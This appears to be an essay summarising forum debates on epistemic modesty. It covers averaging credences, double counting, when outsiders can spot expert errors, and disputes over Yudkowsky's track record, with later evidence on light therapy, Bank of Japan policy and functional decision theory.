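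Halstead had treated AI researchers as the experts on when human-level AI would arrive, but he later questioned this because they had shown skill at AI research, not at long-range forecasting. A reader had raised the same problem about medicine, saying that educated Americans tended to treat anyone with a medical degree as an expert on how air carries a virus around a room. Even someone determined to defer must therefore first decide which skill the question requires.

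### Counting the same opinion twice

Modest people can also mislead one another, as Lewis showed by adding a third person, Charlie, to the oak-tree example. Adam's impression is 0.8, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 0.4, so the average is about 0.53. If Beatrice has already deferred halfway to Adam and announces 0.6, Charlie averages 0.8, 0.6 and his own 0.4, and gets 0.6. Adam's impression then has half the weight in Charlie's result and Beatrice's only a sixth, because the credence Beatrice announced already gave half its weight to Adam's impression.

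Adding more people doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose seven more arrive, one at a time, each with an impression of 0.4, and each announces the average of that impression and everything announced so far. All seven will announce 0.6. Nine of the ten people started at 0.4 and the average impression is 0.44, but a listener would hear nine people say 0.6 and one say 0.8. One commenter compared this to "herding" in political polling, where pollsters adjust their results towards one another's, which makes the average of the polls less accurate.

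A later commenter reported unpublished simulations of people guessing a cow's weight in turn. Each guess mixed the person's own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. The more weight people gave to the earlier guesses, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. But deferring more improved each person's own guess until the earlier guesses made up about 78 per cent of it, so people had an incentive to defer more than was good for the group. At that level, the typical error of a crowd of a hundred would be about 40 per cent of that of one person guessing alone, compared with 10 per cent if everyone had guessed independently. The commenter stressed that the results depended on the model's assumptions.

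As a remedy, Lewis proposed that people state their impressions and usually keep their all-things-considered credences to themselves. Zabel wanted them to state both. Most of the reasonable, intelligent people she knew had never explicitly drawn the distinction, so listeners couldn't tell which kind of credence they were hearing. If people were going to give only one, she preferred the impression, and she worried that appeals for modesty would push them to give only the all-things-considered credence. Lewis agreed that this was a risk. He thought double counting did limited harm for the time being, because most people outside these communities weren't modest enough to cause much of it.

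The choice between the two credences matters even more if people multiply odds instead of averaging probabilities, as another late commenter recommended. This rule, proposed by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran and others, lets people with independent evidence become more confident together than any of them was alone. Adam's 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and a credence of 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying the three impressions gives 16 to 9, or 0.64. If Beatrice multiplies Adam's odds into hers before Charlie hears them, the result is 64 to 9, or 0.88. Counting Adam twice therefore raises the answer by 0.24, compared with about 0.07 under averaging.

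Readers also disagreed about what an impression includes. In *Independent impressions*, a later EA Forum post, MichaelA allowed it to include other people's reasons, as far as one knows them, but not the mere fact that they hold the view. A commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that people at MIRI usually contrasted an "inside-view model" with a "belief", and suggested using three categories instead. Suppose a writer's detailed plan says a report will take 10 days. Her reports usually take half as long again as planned, so before consulting anyone she should expect 15. Two colleagues who are as good at judging this as she is both expect 21, and the average of the three estimates is 19. Her inside-view model gives 10, what the commenter called her private signal is 15, and her all-things-considered belief is 19. She should tell her colleagues 15, which already corrects for her optimism but doesn't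 use their estimates.

Forum readers raised two problems with keeping one of the credences private. One LessWrong reader thought that people who published their impressions but acted on something else would look either dishonest or bad at acting on their beliefs. A researcher who warned everyone that dental floss was dangerous but kept flossing would have to explain why. A commenter on the EA Forum added that people also infer opinions from actions. If a donor defers to others when choosing a charity, people may take the donation as evidence of the donor's own opinion and count the others' view again. Stating both credences, as Zabel proposed, deals with the first problem, but the second remains whenever people see the donation without hearing the explanation.

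The distinction settles some of the dispute. Halstead found it strange that Sumner still believed his own view of macroeconomics when he could see no objective reason to prefer it to Paul Krugman's. He thought Sumner should either become agnostic or stop treating Krugman as a peer. Lewis replied that Sumner was only defending an impression. Yudkowsky was familiar with this way of speaking, since he and Salamon had both commented on Finney's 2008 post. He and Lewis could therefore agree that an outsider who thinks the Bank of Japan is making a mistake should say so and explain why, though they would still disagree about how much the outsider should bet on it.

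### Whether Yudkowsky attacked a straw man

A LessWrong commenter whom others addressed as Said accused Yudkowsky of confusing modesty with following the majority. The commenter cited the sunk-cost lesson that Yudkowsky had scripted against Salamon's advice. Yudkowsky had written that modesty wouldn't have helped him, because two people don't make a majority and neither of them belonged to an academic mainstream. He added that anyone going by reputation would have backed him, since he was then better known than Salamon for teaching rationality.

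Said thought that neither Yudkowsky nor Salamon would have impressed an outsider, and that a modest person would have told them both to ask someone with real teaching experience how to teach this lesson. On this view, Yudkowsky left out the best option when he reflected at length on whether to trust himself or Salamon.

Another commenter asked who the experts were supposed to be. The commenter said that schoolteachers and lecturers don't teach people to overcome biases, and that the psychologists who discovered the biases say they know little about correcting them. Said replied that an expert could be useful without having taught the exact subject. His mother designed curricula, and he thought people outside education would be surprised by how much its practitioners know. He argued that anyone who dismissed that knowledge would have to believe that teaching rationality was almost entirely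 unlike teaching anything else, and could know that only by consulting a teacher.

One reader had tried to study education research and found it full of jargon. The reader added that, according to figures Bill Gates had presented, teachers with a master's degree in education got no better results than those without one. Said replied that he had meant working teachers with a good reputation, not academics who write about teaching. If the figures are right, they are a reason to doubt education degrees, but they don't show that experienced teachers have nothing to offer.

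The commenter who had asked about experts then said that one of the founders of the Center for Applied Rationality, where Salamon worked, had a doctorate in maths or science education, so the organisation had probably sought such advice early on. Said asked what Yudkowsky's story was about in that case. He didn't object to trying an improvised class if it took almost no effort, but he thought two people with no expertise shouldn't work on a plan for months before asking someone who had it. Another reader said that Yudkowsky would surely have taken a consensus among education specialists into account if there had been one, and that neither side should treat this as the real disagreement.

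Said was right that Yudkowsky had considered too few people to defer to, but his example doesn't show that Yudkowsky misunderstood modesty altogether, because a modest person still has to work out that experienced teachers are the relevant experts. Yudkowsky also learned from the failure that Salamon's judgement was at least as good as his, which no general rule could have told him. He treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly. Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems limited to answering questions are worth studying, but he re-examines the idea from time to time because Bostrom, who knows about his doubts, still thinks they may be important. Lewis would presumably want him to change his credence as well as re-examine it.

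Another LessWrong reader thought Yudkowsky's general argument against modesty was bound to fail, because sensible people are modest only about particular questions. In the reader's view, this was why Yudkowsky's friend could recommend deferring to others and still refuse to average his views on God with everyone else's. The reader preferred the book's chapters on central banks and medicine, which challenge modesty in specific cases where a modest person might have defended it. Limiting modesty to particular questions is a reasonable defence of the friend, but Lewis can't use it, because he recommended modesty "in virtually all cases".

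## The forum threads on how often experts fail and who can tell

People can agree on who the experts are and still disagree about how often those experts are badly wrong and whether an outsider can tell when. In the EA Forum thread on Lewis's essay, a commenter whom others called Rob, almost certainly Rob Bensinger of MIRI, defended Yudkowsky's side and tried to work out with Lewis where they disagreed.

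### What Bensinger and Lewis thought divided them

Bensinger thought the two sides disagreed about how hard it is in practice to spot important institutions failing in large ways, not about how an ideal reasoner would treat other people's opinions. The difficulty might vary by institution, so the two sides might agree about American national politics and disagree about universities. They also seemed to disagree about how hard it is for people to judge their own accuracy, and how far people should trust their evidence about it.

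Bensinger thought Lewis saw overconfidence as the bigger problem among committed effective altruists, while Yudkowsky saw underconfidence. This led them to different remedies. Lewis wanted people to rein in their own views as a general policy, while critics of modesty preferred to correct particular biases in particular people, because a rule like "be less confident" is easy to overdo. Bensinger's list ended with the overall track records of modest and less modest approaches, and the track record of modesty's critics.

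A later commenter quoted a review of experiments in which people could learn from what others said or did. People gave this information too little weight in 45 studies and too much in four. That supports Lewis's view about people in general, but effective altruists may differ. Lewis accused them of "fawning obeisance" to a few thought leaders, which another commenter found hard to reconcile with the movement's reputation for constant argument. If Lewis was right, effective altruists deferred too much to one another and too little to outside experts, so making them more or less confident in general wouldn't fix both problems.

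Lewis agreed that Bensinger's list covered the main disagreements, but he thought Yudkowsky's view came down to two claims. One is that on a fairly large number of questions, the apparent experts do so badly that a reasonable rationalist could expect to do better. The other is that people can reliably identify these questions. If both are true, people may bet confidently against the experts. If not, he thought they should defer.

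### Picking out the experts' mistakes

Even when experts are often wrong, outsiders may have no way to do better. Halstead pointed out that almost all the most intelligent philosophers of the nineteenth century were idealists, who think that reality is fundamentally mental. Lewis replied that spotting such errors in hindsight does little to help people spot them in advance, and that dissenting schools picked at random have surely done even worse than the experts.

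An invented example shows how much skill it takes to tell when experts are wrong. Suppose that experts are wrong on 10 questions out of 100. A critic flags 7 of the 10 errors (70 per cent) and 18 of the 90 correct views (20 per cent), so she has real skill. Yet the experts are wrong on only 7 of the 25 questions she flags, or 28 per cent. She does nearly three times as well as someone flagging questions at random, but she is still mistaken in most of her disagreements. Lewis writes in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that most mavericks who think they have evidence against a consensus are mistaken, and this can be true even if many of them are good judges.

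The result also depends on how often the experts fail. If they were wrong on 30 questions out of 100, the same critic would flag 21 errors and 14 correct views, so she would be right in 60 per cent of her disagreements. If she believes the experts' failure rate is 30 per cent when it is really 10, she will expect to be right in most of her disagreements but will be wrong in 72 per cent of them. When a question has more than two possible answers, the critic and the experts may both be wrong.

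Lewis's essay suggests ways to avoid false alarms. He asks anyone who dismisses the experts, "How are you better?" Showing that economists forecast badly doesn't help someone whose own forecasts are no better, and political bias may affect an amateur economist as much as a professor. Even a bias that affects only the experts may matter less than their extra knowledge. Drug companies, for example, have bad incentives but still gain by finding drugs that work. And even if professional philosophers were too biased to trust about consciousness, intelligent people outside universities who had thought about it for years might also reject the dissenter's view. If checks like these cut the critic's false alarms from 18 to 9, her success rate would rise from 28 to 44 per cent.

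A LessWrong commenter thought Lewis had assumed away the cases that matter most. Averaging works well if people's credences scatter around the one an ideal, fully informed reasoner would hold. The commenter imagined a small group that disagrees with a larger and older one. If the small group knew nothing else, it should move towards the larger group's credence. But it usually has some reason to suspect the larger group of bias, and it has deliberately looked for the question on which the larger group is most likely to be wrong.

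Lewis does allow for biased groups. He imagines a population of perfect reasoners who wake up having lost some of their knowledge and ability, and who can't remember what they all believed the day before. They try to reconstruct those beliefs from their present opinions, and if one group shows a bias that the others lack, they correct for it first. So he doesn't need to assume that experts' opinions always scatter around the truth. But his answer leaves open whether contrarians can find biases by looking for them.

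Looking for more warning signs can certainly help. If the critic in the example waits for two independent signs instead of one, each as accurate as the original, she flags on average 4.9 of the 10 errors and 3.6 of the 90 correct views. The experts are then wrong in 58 per cent of the cases she flags. Two signs with a common cause, such as two complaints from the same disgruntled researcher, would help much less.

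But a critic who looks for the experts' largest errors also tends to pick questions where her own errors are large. Suppose that on each of 100 questions the experts are typically off by 1 point in either direction, that the critic's estimate of their error is itself typically off by 2 points, and that both follow a bell curve. The largest error she sees will on average be about 6.1 points, of which only about 1.2 are real. The experts do tend to be wrong there in the direction she suspects, so she has done better than choosing at random, but she thinks their error is about five times as large as it is. The LessWrong commenter was right that contrarians' choice of questions weakens the case for simple averaging, but that choice also gives contrarians a reason to discount their own estimates heavily.

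Outsiders can sometimes reject expert advice without finding a factual error. An EA Forum commenter pointed out that advice often contains a preference that even the experts may not notice. British guidelines advise men to drink no more than 14 units of alcohol a week, and whoever set that limit had to decide how much health is worth giving up for pleasure. Someone who gets more pleasure from drinking than the guidelines assume can accept all the medical facts and still drink more. Lewis exempts matters of taste from modesty, so he could agree. This argument doesn't apply to the Bank of Japan dispute, which was about what looser money would do.

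### The dispute over the track record

Hanson had asked for evidence that people with Yudkowsky's training judge disputes more reliably, and Bensinger thought the record already provided some. He wrote that Yudkowsky and his social circle had "a really strong epistemic track record", and guessed that Lewis would cite the same record in favour of modesty. Lewis did, crediting the rationalist community with one big win, on AI, and little else. He called the book's main examples "pretty weak", because Yudkowsky had taken his argument about the Bank of Japan from a recognised authority and had tried the bright lights on only one patient. Yudkowsky also reported a failure in the book, a big bet on the diet writer Gary Taubes.

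Lewis added that specialists were usually unimpressed by the rationalists' answers on God, animal consciousness, free will and quantum mechanics, even when they agreed with the conclusions. He is an atheist, but he found LessWrong's case against theism rudimentary compared with the academic debate. One commenter said Lewis's account of specialists didn't match their experience of talking to physicists. Another saw little reason to expect the more sophisticated argument to be the true one. A simple argument can be right, but Lewis also complained that the rationalists seldom answered the objections of people who disagreed. Without answering those objections, they could hardly know that their own argument was right.

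Bensinger attributed the specialists' reaction to the slow spread of ideas. He said that only some philosophers deeply understood the work of Claude Shannon, Ray Solomonoff and E. T. Jaynes on how to learn from evidence, although many of its main insights were over fifty years old. Someone who brought these ideas into old debates might make progress on several questions at once, because the same tools apply to consciousness, free will and rational choice. He noted that the writer Gary Drescher had independently reached largely the same conclusions as Yudkowsky.

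Lewis answered that the approach wasn't very new. The logical positivists had tried something similar about a century earlier, and W. V. Quine about half a century earlier, and philosophers who knew their work well had not found it extraordinarily persuasive. He suggested that the rationalist approach appeals most to people who don't know the subject. Bensinger thought the comparison was loose and that it would be more useful to ask why philosophers hadn't widely adopted Jaynes's work. Drescher's agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Bensinger said Drescher had used the same method and background ideas as Yudkowsky, so the two are likely to share some mistakes.

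Bensinger and Lewis disagreed more specifically about decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky and Wei Dai had made big advances in it. Under functional decision theory, which grew out of this work, people should choose as if they were setting the result of their decision procedure everywhere it is used, including in the mind of someone predicting them. Lewis had heard that the academics who knew about the work were lukewarm at best and scathing at worst. The philosopher David Chalmers had said he was disappointed that nobody had made it rigorous, and one decision theorist thought it a bit sloppy. Lewis admitted that he hadn't studied the theory himself. Someone replied, recommending two papers from 2017 as much better introductions than Yudkowsky's older one.

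Neither Lewis nor Bensinger could win the argument on the other's terms, because they disagreed about who could judge it. Lewis counted the experts' disapproval against the rationalists, which assumes that the experts are the better judges, while Bensinger wanted to hear what was wrong with the arguments themselves, as if non-specialists could settle the matter by examining them. Lewis acknowledged that the specialists would react the same way whether the rationalists were right and the field was failing, or the rationalists were overconfident. He favoured the second explanation partly because the rationalists believed they had outdone the experts in an implausible number of fields.

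Bets have definite results, so they avoid this problem. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky admitted to an "amazing bet-losing capability", while the economist Bryan Caplan, who almost always sides with the consensus, had won all his bets. But someone who bets against the consensus should expect to lose often and win more when they do win, so the number of bets each man won is little evidence of his judgement without the odds. The critic in the earlier example would lose 72 bets out of 100. If she staked one unit on each bet at odds of 9 to 1, which are fair if the experts have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, she would win 252 units on the other 28 and finish 180 ahead.

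The commenter also quoted Carl Shulman, who had written that Yudkowsky's approach had led him "astray repeatedly" and that he hadn't seen as many successes. Shulman then joined the thread to explain. He credited Yudkowsky with several striking successes, and thought Yudkowsky had done enough work on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics to disagree with other people about it. He hadn't seen comparable work from Yudkowsky on nutrition or on the role of precedent in common law. Shulman thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often institutions and fields are dysfunctional, and should look harder for good reasons behind what they do. This criticism is more useful than a single verdict on Yudkowsky's record because it identifies an estimate he should lower and a habit that would reduce his false alarms.

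An EA Forum reader who had just interviewed Tetlock suggested a cleaner test. Yudkowsky could enter a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, and try to qualify as a "superforecaster", the name for the most accurate participants. Doing so would have been consistent with his own advice. In the book, he describes asking to see the code for AI experiments before learning the results so that he could test his predictions.

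The reader thought Tetlock's research favoured modesty, because carefully combined forecasts beat almost every individual. Another commenter expected Yudkowsky to accept that, and thought the disagreement was about how to combine forecasts. In this commenter's view, everyone would give more weight to people with good past scores, but critics of modesty would also give more weight to people who reason well, such as those who revise their forecasts often. The commenter thought modest people would doubt that this extra weighting helps. The difference matters most where nobody has a record yet. The reader agreed that superforecasters should usually pay little attention to everyone else, and reported Tetlock's estimate that other people's predictions were 10 to 30 times less useful.

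They also argued about a finding that an average of ordinary forecasts becomes more accurate when researchers push it further from 50 per cent, while an average of superforecasts becomes less accurate. One commenter thought this showed that superforecasters weren't modest. The reader thought it showed the opposite, and gave the example of two people estimating how often a coin lands heads. To add some numbers, suppose each starts with a belief equivalent to having seen ten heads and ten tails, then sees 18 heads in 20 new tosses and estimates 0.7. If they saw different tosses, together they have seen 36 heads in 40, and the right estimate is 46/60, or about 0.77. People who give each other's evidence full weight will reach that estimate themselves, leaving the researchers nothing to correct. The commenter replied that superforecasters might instead be ignoring weaker forecasters. The finding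 fits both explanations, so it doesn't favour either side.

### What later evidence shows

In 2022 Julia Sandkühler and colleagues reported a randomised trial of Yudkowsky's lighting idea in 62 patients with seasonal affective disorder. One group spent at least six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home, and the other spent 30 minutes a day in front of a standard light box. After four weeks both groups had improved by about the same amount. Within the bright-room group, patients who got more light tended to improve more. Yudkowsky was right that the idea deserved a trial, but this one didn't show that it works better than the usual treatment. It also didn't settle whether more light helps people who, like his wife, get no benefit from a light box.

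The Bank of Japan's new policy had mixed results. Inflation did not settle at the 2 per cent target within the two years Kuroda had planned, and growth almost stopped in 2014, when the government raised the consumption tax. Unemployment fell from about 4 per cent in 2013 to 2.4 per cent in 2019. In a review published in December 2024, the bank concluded that its policy had helped the economy overall but had raised inflation expectations less than hoped. These results support Yudkowsky more on the direction of the policy than on the size of the gain.

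Academic philosophers have taken functional decision theory more seriously than Lewis described, but specialists have not come to agree that it is the advance Bensinger took it to be. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, one of the two papers recommended to Lewis, came out in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's paper on the theory for a journal, wrote in 2018 that it still had serious problems after a round of revisions and that the editors had rejected it. William MacAskill published another critique of the theory in 2019.

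In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 EA Forum post, Ben Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's own predictions. One example was Yudkowsky's prediction in 1999, at about age 20, that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would by default cause human extinction. Garfinkel focused on the bad parts of the record because newcomers seemed unaware of them, so his list can't show how often Yudkowsky is right. He also thought Yudkowsky's pessimistic "Death with Dignity" post had influenced the community without offering substantial arguments, which supports Lewis's complaint about thought leaders.

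In a later LessWrong dispute, Bensinger complained that critics were applying two standards. They said Yudkowsky had no forecasting record because he lacked a long series of scored predictions, then called his record poor on evidence that didn't meet this standard. The complaint was fair, but the strict standard would also exclude most of the evidence for the strong record that Bensinger had claimed in 2017.

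Even a good record might not settle how much to trust the people who have it. *Ingroup Deference*, another EA Forum post, considers giving effective altruists' views more weight on all questions if they have done well on questions where they disagreed with the mainstream. Its writer acknowledges that a modest person could object, since other people can see the same record and may think it deserves less weight. A public list of scored predictions would leave less room for this disagreement than a handful of famous successes and failures, which each side counts differently.
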